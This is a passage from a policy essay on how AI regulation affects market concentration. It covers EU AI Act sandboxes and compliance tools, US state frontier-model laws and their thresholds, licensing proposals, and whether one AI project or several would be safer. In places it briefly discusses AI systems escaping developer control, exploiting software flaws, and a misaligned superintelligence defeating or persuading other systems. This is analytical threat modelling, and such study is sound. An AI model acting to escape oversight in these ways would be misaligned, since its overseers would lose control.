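This is centralization in the sense of fewer regulators, and it happened because experts were scarce and doing the same job 27 times was expensive. It reflects the market more than it shapes it, since only a few companies build general-purpose models. But it is more convenient for those companies. One that puts its own model into its own product will deal with a single authority, while a start-up that builds the same product on another company's model will still deal with national authorities, and may have to satisfy several that interpret the rules differently. Legal technology companies told Kilian and colleagues that national rules on professional secrecy already conflict with the logging that EU law requires.

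### Sandboxes

The Act's main practical help for small firms is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where a company can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision. SMEs have priority access. In May 2025, however, only Spain had a sandbox ready, and Spain was still testing it, according to Toffaletti. Denmark, France and Luxembourg planned to adapt their existing sandboxes, and ten countries had not proposed a law to create one.

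The Omnibus gives countries until 2 August 2027 to set up sandboxes. If they all use the full time, a firm with a hiring system will have four months in a sandbox before the duties begin, but companies say they need a year for a single standard. The German AI Association also wanted authorities to presume that a system meets the law once it has successfully left a sandbox, which would give small firms a result to show their customers.

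The AI Office may now open an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to SMEs, start-ups and small mid-caps, but Lewis Silkin notes that it is for the systems the AI Office supervises. Few small firms run a very large platform or build their own general-purpose model, so the priority probably helps them less than it appears to.

### Free tools for small developers

A small firm that cannot afford a lawyer may use software to check its AI system against the Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 such tools and examined 12 of the more popular ones, including the Commission's own. Eight of the 12 are online questionnaires. The researchers entered six invented test cases, including a program that screens CVs, into each questionnaire and collected 48 reports.

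Ten of the 12 tools cover whether a system is banned or high-risk, but only four or five cover each of the main duties that follow, such as data checks, documentation, logging and human oversight. The tools therefore help with the cheap first step and mostly stop where F begins. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", only 52 gave the user an instruction, and most of the others restated a legal duty. One chatbot classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. Tao and colleagues warn that such tools can give people a false sense of compliance.

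The results are weak evidence against the idea that software could cut F. The researchers chose the tools in September 2025, and only two used AI. Given the same prompt, a chatbot answered incorrectly when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and correctly on the newer GPT-5. A current model that could read a firm's code and test results might draft much of the file, which no questionnaire does.

Many small developers have not yet reacted publicly to the Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for references to it on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and data. The search covered the descriptions, called cards, of more than 4.2 million models, datasets and demonstration programs. Two people read all 2,000 matches and found that only 1,394 cards, or 0.033% of the total, actually mentioned the Act.

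About four fifths of those cards included a short statement about compliance or responsibility. These statements mostly covered who was responsible, often the user, rather than how anyone had complied. Nine cards said the Act did not apply, and one of these relied on a computing threshold that appears only in non-binding guidelines. One person started ten of the 15 discussions in which users alleged a violation, and other users reported that person as spam in three of them. The owner of the Stable Diffusion image models cited the Act as one reason for retiring two old versions, so the law has had some effect on what people can download.

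Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected the cards in September 2026, when the duties for general-purpose models and some transparency rules applied but the high-risk duties did not. Freely licensed models are exempt from some of the paperwork, and a company may keep its legal files elsewhere, so omissions from the cards do not prove that people are breaking the law. They also cannot show whether the Act has driven anyone away, because the study did not count models that developers decided not to share. The omissions do show that the Act has not yet made small developers' documentation uniform.

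The researchers want Hugging Face to check automatically whether a model needs documentation under the Act and to offer templates for it. The platform would then pay most of the fixed cost of compliance once for all its users. A lone developer could comply in an afternoon by filling in the same form as everyone else.

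## Frontier-model laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws that cover developers based on the size of their models and sales, whereas the EU's high-risk rules can cover a ten-person firm because of what its program does. The state laws' heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Size thresholds are the usual way to spare small firms fixed compliance costs, so the laws' effect on centralization depends heavily on where lawmakers set the threshold and how it affects firms on either side.

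### The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and pay for outside audits. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model did grave harm. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning another company's covered model (training it further on new data) would have taken on the same duties for the new version.

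Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, describes a similar criticism, that the threshold could miss smaller models that gained worrying abilities through more efficient training.

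Newsom's stated reasons could have led to a law with a wider reach, but the next bill, SB 53, placed lighter requirements on fewer developers. It relied on disclosure instead of liability. An earlier version required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025, lawmakers had dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They had also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers were covered. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that these changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

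New York went through the same process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

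Illinois brought the audits back in SB 315. Most of the technology lobby opposed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. In these negotiations, industry pressure mainly lightened the duties of the largest companies. California's higher revenue threshold also exempted their mid-sized rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big companies were using the law to hold back small ones.

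### What the three laws require

The laws all define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any company that trains such a model has a few basic duties, and it has many more if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
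| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation |

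The source for New York's penalties is Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the source for Illinois's is Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

California's statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how the two tiers work. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and must not retaliate against staff who warn of catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make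 a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it involves outside evaluators. It must summarize the results of its risk assessments in each release report. Every three months or so, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

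The companies write these frameworks themselves. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This approach leaves much more room for local knowledge than the EU's list of required documents. But California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. A company that commits to a specific test and pass mark is easier to inspect and sue than one that commits to "appropriate" testing.

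Illinois's audits address part of this problem. The auditor must be independent and have experience with frontier-model safety, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that auditors will see the unredacted documents. They will check whether a company has substantially complied with its framework, so a company that follows a weak one could still pass.

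### What compliance costs

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, estimated in 2023 that complying with the EU's planned rules for general-purpose models would cost 0.07 to 1.34% of the cost of building one. If the tests and paperwork cost about the same for any model, the percentage is highest for the cheapest models. These figures are also for developers that build a model from scratch. A firm that adapts an existing model spends far less on development, so the same paperwork would be a much larger share of its costs.

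Training costs have risen since then. To see what a model at the 10^26 line costs, suppose that a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, that training uses 40% of this capacity, and that the chip rents for $2 an hour:

1. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
2. The run takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million.

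Compliance for this model would cost between about $97,000 and $1.9 million, based on The Future Society's percentages. A model trained with ten times as much computing power would cost about $1.4 billion, and the same $1.9 million would be 0.13% of that. Counting salaries, experiments and failed runs would reduce the share further.

The American laws are too new for anyone to have measured their costs. In 2025 Will Rinehart wrote in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the economic effects of AI rules remained largely unexplored. A rough guess can still show the effect of the revenue line. Suppose the full set of duties costs $6 million a year, with $4 million for ten people at $400,000 each and $2 million for outside testing and audits, and the basic duties cost $50,000.

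| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost under the laws | Share of revenue | Share if everyone had the full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $50,000 | 0.25% | 30% |
| $499 million | $50,000 | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| $501 million | $6 million | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $50 billion | $6 million | 0.012% | 0.012% |

The largest company would probably pay more than $6 million, since it releases more models, but even at $60 million its share would be 0.12%. The threshold removes almost all the burden from the start-up and leaves the heaviest relative burden on companies just above it.

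Penalties follow the same pattern because their caps do not depend on a company's size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The GDPR's cap of 4% of revenue would let a regulator fine the larger company up to $2 billion.

### On either side of $500 million

A company just below the revenue threshold has a reason to stay there. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs almost $30 million in extra sales to pay for the $6 million in new duties, so it would be better off with sales of $499 million than $520 million. A company growing by 50% a year gets through that range in under two months, while one growing by 5% takes more than a year. Frontier developers that survive tend to grow quickly, so the threshold probably discourages few of them from growing. Developers also have time to prepare,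 because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

Splitting the company in two would not help it avoid the full duties, since the law counts the combined revenue of all firms under common control. Under the same rule, a small laboratory that sells a controlling stake to a big company takes on the full duties the next year, which gives it a slight reason to stay independent.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though, because it excludes investors' money. A laboratory could raise $2 billion and train one of the most capable models in the world, but if it sold nothing, California would require no safety framework and no summary of its risk assessments. The statute's penalty clause also covers only large developers, so the attorney general cannot use those fines to enforce smaller developers' duties to publish and report. Employees of smaller developers can still sue if the company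 punishes them for raising concerns.

When a law applies only above a certain amount of computing power, developers have a reason to count it in ways that keep them under the threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to American customers who split bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 at which banks must report them. California closes one loophole by counting fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10^26 threshold. But a company can still use a large model to train a smaller one to imitate it, a technique called distillation, and release only the smaller model. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models, but amendments removed that coverage.

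### A line that ages

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) argues that a threshold of 10^26 operations can catch ordinary models and miss dangerous ones. This argument is better than the Center's estimate of what the EU's AI Act would cost, which applied CEPS's 17% figure too widely. No model on the market had reached the threshold when President Biden's administration first used it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which the threshold does not count.

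The revenue test softens the first problem. As computing gets cheaper, a start-up may well train a model above the 10^26 threshold, but it will owe only the basic duties until its sales reach $500 million. Inflation will lower the real value of that revenue threshold, because the statute does not adjust for it. At 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money. This is a much slower change than the one affecting the computing threshold.

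California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and give its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders could check. Only the legislature can change the definitions, so an outdated one may last for years. New York gave a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), which should let the state respond faster but puts more decisions in one office. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53, provided the state keeps its definition of the frontier up to date.

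### Small firms that build on a large model

Suppose the ten-person firm downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it to rank job applicants. California's definition of a frontier model counts both the original training and any later changes, so the adapted model may be a frontier model. But to count as a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Together, the two definitions seem to exclude the firm. They would also exclude a company that spent $10 million on fine-tuning, the amount at which SB 1047 would have applied.

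The law may still affect the firm through its contracts. Thompson Coburn, a law firm that advises businesses on the Illinois act, expects developers to pass some of their obligations on to customers. Developers may ask customers to use a model only for disclosed purposes, report misuse or incidents, and cooperate with audits. Complying with these terms would cost a small customer nearly as much as a large one, and a small customer has less power to refuse them. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has less contact with the developer, but the model's licence can also impose conditions.

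The ten-person firm could also benefit from the release reports, which are free to read. Those of large developers include the results of risk assessments that the firm could never afford to run, and it could use them to compare suppliers, as a buyer in Philadelphia could use the Ohio survey. But the assessments cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they would not help the firm find out whether its program misjudges people who changed careers. Hiring falls under separate state rules on automated decisions and discrimination, and the frontier laws' thresholds don't exempt the firm from those.

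### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would go further than the revenue test. Most people in the debate over AI rules want to regulate either models or their uses. Those who favour rules on uses hope to leave developers free to experiment, while those who favour rules on models hope to put the work of complying on a few developers so that everybody else can use AI freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that both approaches have serious problems, and that rules on uses can be the more burdensome of the two. The EU's high-risk rules are evidence that use rules can be burdensome, since they apply to thousands of small providers that have never trained a large model.

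Their alternative is to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. The law could apply to any company whose total yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount. This threshold would become outdated less easily than a limit on one training run, because a company can also make its systems more capable by combining several models or giving them more time to compute each answer. A start-up would know from its budget that the law did not apply, without having to count the operations used in training.

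Many of the dangers also arise between releases. Thieves may steal an unreleased model, or staff may give it too much freedom inside the company's own systems. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for these dangers. SB 53 already follows this approach in part, since its frameworks cover security and internal use across the whole company, but its release reports still cover individual models.

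One objection to exempting small companies is that they can make dangerous models too. Distillation makes this cheaper, as does fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. California's legislature found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. If they do, a threshold that spares small firms will fail to cover the companies creating those risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is strongest while frontier models remain very expensive.

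Spending is also harder for outsiders to verify than sales, because a company can decide what to call research. A regulator that deals with only five companies will come to understand them well, but that familiarity could lead to the regulatory capture that critics fear. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies such a rule would cover.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that laws on different risks need different tests for which companies to cover. Company size may be a sensible test for catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it would be a bad one for discrimination in hiring, because a small firm's program can harm an applicant as much as a large firm's.

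### The first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and there is little public evidence of its effects. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary of safety incidents each year, starting on 1 January 2027. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders are unlikely to learn much beyond the summaries. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out the law, that AI models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They still consider basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports. The law also provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power, but even the planning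 depends on budget funding.

The clearest effect so far is on other lawmakers. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer can largely use one framework for all three, so it does not have to pay the fixed cost three times. Practice is becoming more uniform, but there are more regulators, since each state has its own office to receive reports. Within California, the number of possible regulators fell because SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

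### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to replace this arrangement. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws and has contested every federal move against them since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

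In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have federal duties on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. The draft also provides for independent verification organizations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

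The draft defines a frontier model as the states do, so the main change would be who enforces the rules. The saving for large developers would be modest, since the states already ask for much the same documents. States could no longer try something different, as Illinois did with audits.

The draft had not become law by early December 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want stricter rules than the president will accept. Any bill would then have to survive a veto, and Londono hopes this will produce a light federal law. If no federal law passes, the audits in Illinois will begin in January 2028.

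## Proposals to license frontier AI or run it as one project

None of the three state laws lets an official stop a company from training a model. Several proposals would create that power, and some would restrict frontier AI to a handful of approved firms or a single project. Their supporters want few developers because a small number is easier to monitor, so the centralization is intentional, whereas under the GDPR it was at most a side effect.

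### Why a few developers are easier to watch

Advisers to the American government made this argument about atomic energy in the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report. They concluded that inspectors could not police countries that ran their own uranium plants. A plant that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that makes bomb material, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. The advisers wanted an international authority to own every dangerous plant, so that inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone else had one. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States presented to the United Nations.

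Training a frontier model is also hard to hide. On the assumptions used earlier, a model at the 10^26 threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), a developer needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the chips need about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. Inspectors can find a building like that through its power supply, and few companies can afford one.

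Restricting who can build frontier AI gets harder as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves about every eight months. If that continues, a developer could match a model trained on about 32,000 chips four years later with about 500, which would fit in a small rented data centre.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general case for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would destroy the civilization that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and huge factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by baking sand in a microwave oven. If only one person in ten million wanted to use such a weapon,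 there would be 800 such people in a world of eight billion.

Bostrom thinks today's world would probably not survive a black ball, because the police cannot reliably stop individuals in advance and countries cannot reliably enforce agreements on one another. He sees most promise in very effective preventive policing and global governance. At the extreme, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors for signs of weapon-making. He does not claim that a black ball exists, and he accepts that such surveillance could entrench a tyranny. His argument supports central control of AI only if AI gives small groups a destructive ability that defenders can't match and the controllers are less dangerous than the people they control.

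### Power to block training

The fullest recent plan comes from a developer. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to a summary by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The law would require:

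- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally
- tests by government agencies or by outside testers that they license
- evaluators who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one
- a halt to training or deployment when a model reaches certain abilities without matching gains in safety and security

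Officials could block both commercial releases and training inside a company. This comes close to licensing, but a company can keep training unless officials block it, rather than having to wait for approval. A slow or understaffed agency therefore does less harm to a newcomer than it would under licensing.

The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants it to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much the wait would delay AI progress if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. The median delay was about two months for AI that can fully automate AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that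 can do nearly all white-collar work, but the ranges were very wide.

One argument for a common rule is that a company that slows down alone risks much of its lead for very little extra safety. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. If a rule made all the leading companies wait, none would lose its place to another.

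The waiting period would probably not protect the leaders from competition. A company just behind the frontier could keep using its own weaker models for research while the leader waited. If the leader is three months ahead, a 90-day wait would use up most of that lead.

The power to block is harder to assess. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still give them the power, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. Such judgement calls made the fictional AI safety agency easy to influence, and Georgia's politicians turned to a lottery to avoid making them.

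Resident evaluators follow the pattern of bank supervision, where supervisors with access to a bank have not always acted on what they found. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. His plan would add a strong federal regulator without removing any state ones. A newcomer would mostly avoid the cost of regulation until it neared the frontier, then face all of it at once, much like a company that crosses California's revenue threshold.

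### The White House Accord

President Trump chose a lighter arrangement on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies that signed: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control over frontier models:

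1. Internal controls track a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

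The accord's main advantage is speed. Six signatures covered most of the American frontier in a day, while Congress had spent more than a year arguing over whether to override the states. Nvidia's signature could matter most if the government ever wanted to restrict training, because a chip seller knows who is buying enough chips for a very large training run. But the accord includes no such restriction, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed the September call to slow down, according to Parekh.

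The accord could still affect smaller companies. The six agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they left open the possibility of governments later turning these into law. Other developers would then have to follow rules that their largest rivals had written. In JTC 21, the committee drafting Europe's AI standards, large companies at least had to argue with academics, civil society groups and small firms, but the accord does not provide for any such opponents.

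### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks objected when Amodei went beyond the accord, calling his plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had already argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. He also considers safety the developers' own job, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

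Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, adds a financial motive. She argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its recent extraordinary pace, the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly.

Licensing has protected incumbents before. From 1935, American trucking companies needed a federal licence for their routes, and existing carriers could object to newcomers. Congress loosened the rules in 1980. By 1990 the number of licensed carriers had more than doubled, to over 40,000, according to the economist Thomas Gale Moore, and licences once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars had lost nearly all their value. But trucking officials decided whether the public needed another carrier, which a safety regulator has no reason to ask. Amodei's plan includes no such test.

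Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when critics accused it of hype or regulatory capture. That is weak evidence, since a company seeking capture would also argue for regulation. The plan's details are better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company writing a law to suit itself would probably have asked for that protection and for a single national rule, and it would not have proposed a waiting period that burdens the leader most.

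Anthropic could still gain from some of the rules. It has already begun working with resident evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost Anthropic less than its rivals. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, but the rise doesn't show whether they expected the plan to keep competitors out.

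Critics on the left worry that AI companies would write rules that are too lenient on themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself. If Sacks is right, lawmakers should drop the plan, while Karpf's objection supports a stricter law written by someone other than the AI companies.

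What happened in the states fits the left's version better, since lobbying there mostly made the companies' duties lighter.

### One laboratory for the world, or for one country

Other proposals would replace competing companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states share one highly secure laboratory for developing the most advanced AI, and that governments enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else. This is the Acheson–Lilienthal plan applied to AI, and it has the same attraction. No company or country would need to race, because none would have a rival, and an inspector who found a very large training run outside the laboratory would know it was illegal.

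A single project also needs the kind of agreement that failed in 1946. The United States and China would each have to give up their own projects and trust the other not to keep a secret one. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues from game theory that a slowdown by one country alone does not work, and describes ways the two could check on each other. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

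A country could set up a single national project without a treaty. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Such a project could bring scattered chips and researchers together, guard them as closely as a weapons programme, and delay a release without losing customers to a competitor. But its supporters mostly want it to win the race against China, so they would not necessarily use that freedom to go slowly.

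*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that a single project could either improve or worsen racing and security. Western companies would stop racing one another, but China might speed up in response to what looked like a military programme. The project could afford better security but would also be the most valuable target in the world for spies. The Manhattan Project was secret and heavily guarded, yet the Soviet Union's first bomb, in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. The paper expresses more confidence that one project would concentrate power, and for that reason it tentatively concludes that a merger would be a mistake. It argues that improving whichever arrangement emerges would be more useful than pushing for a merger.

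### One project or several

Whether fewer developers means less danger depends on what happens after one of them makes a serious mistake. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If no failure can be contained, a single project with the same 2% chance looks almost five times as safe. With several developers, though, the others have capable systems and may be able to contain the one that failed. If their chance of succeeding is c, the chance of a disaster is 9.6% × (1 − c), which falls to 2% when c is about 79%. The mistakes would not be fully independent, because companies copy one another's methods. This lowers the 9.6%, but it also makes the systems meant to contain the failure more likely to have the same flaw.

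People who favour one project tend to think that c is close to zero, since a system clever enough to escape could defeat the others or persuade them to help. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). He argues that humanity could survive a superintelligent system with bad aims if well-behaved systems had much more computing power. That condition cannot be met if the only system is the one with bad aims.

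Having several developers also means several attempts at safety, and each developer can find faults in the others' work. The American government controlled all design of its nuclear weapons, but in 1952 it set up a second laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two later reviewed each other's designs. A single AI project could do the same by running separate teams, although one director could still overrule them.

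Richard Ngo, who warned advocates of regulation about capture, criticizes the safety movement in *Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies* (2024). He argues that its strategies tend to increase its own power, whatever its members intend, because they seek influence over governments, companies and the development of the technology. Outsiders notice this and push back, often before the movement has achieved anything. He recommends putting more effort into competence and legitimacy, such as informing the public, than into gaining control. In an AP-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow. This suggests that the public is open to slowing down, but it doesn't show support for a single project run by a few people.

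Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the free course provider fast.ai, made a harsher case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a licensed company's staff could use the complete model, while everyone else would get a restricted product. If AI is as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, licensing would hand enormous power to the licence holders and to any government or thief that takes the models from them. Howard would regulate uses of AI and leave development open. His argument is weakest where a single misuse could be catastrophic, as with Bostrom's microwave bomb, because enforcing a rule on use after the fact would be too late.

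### Obedient machines and other people's consent

Safety researchers want AI that does what its controllers intend. If they succeed, power could become more concentrated, because obedient AI would remove the leverage that Scott's work-to-rule strikers had. Soldiers and officials have the same leverage because they can change sides, which software cannot do unless somebody builds it to. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup by senior officials collapsed within days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns to overthrow governments or win territory between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time, twice as often as the violent ones, partly because they were better at getting the regime's own people to change sides.

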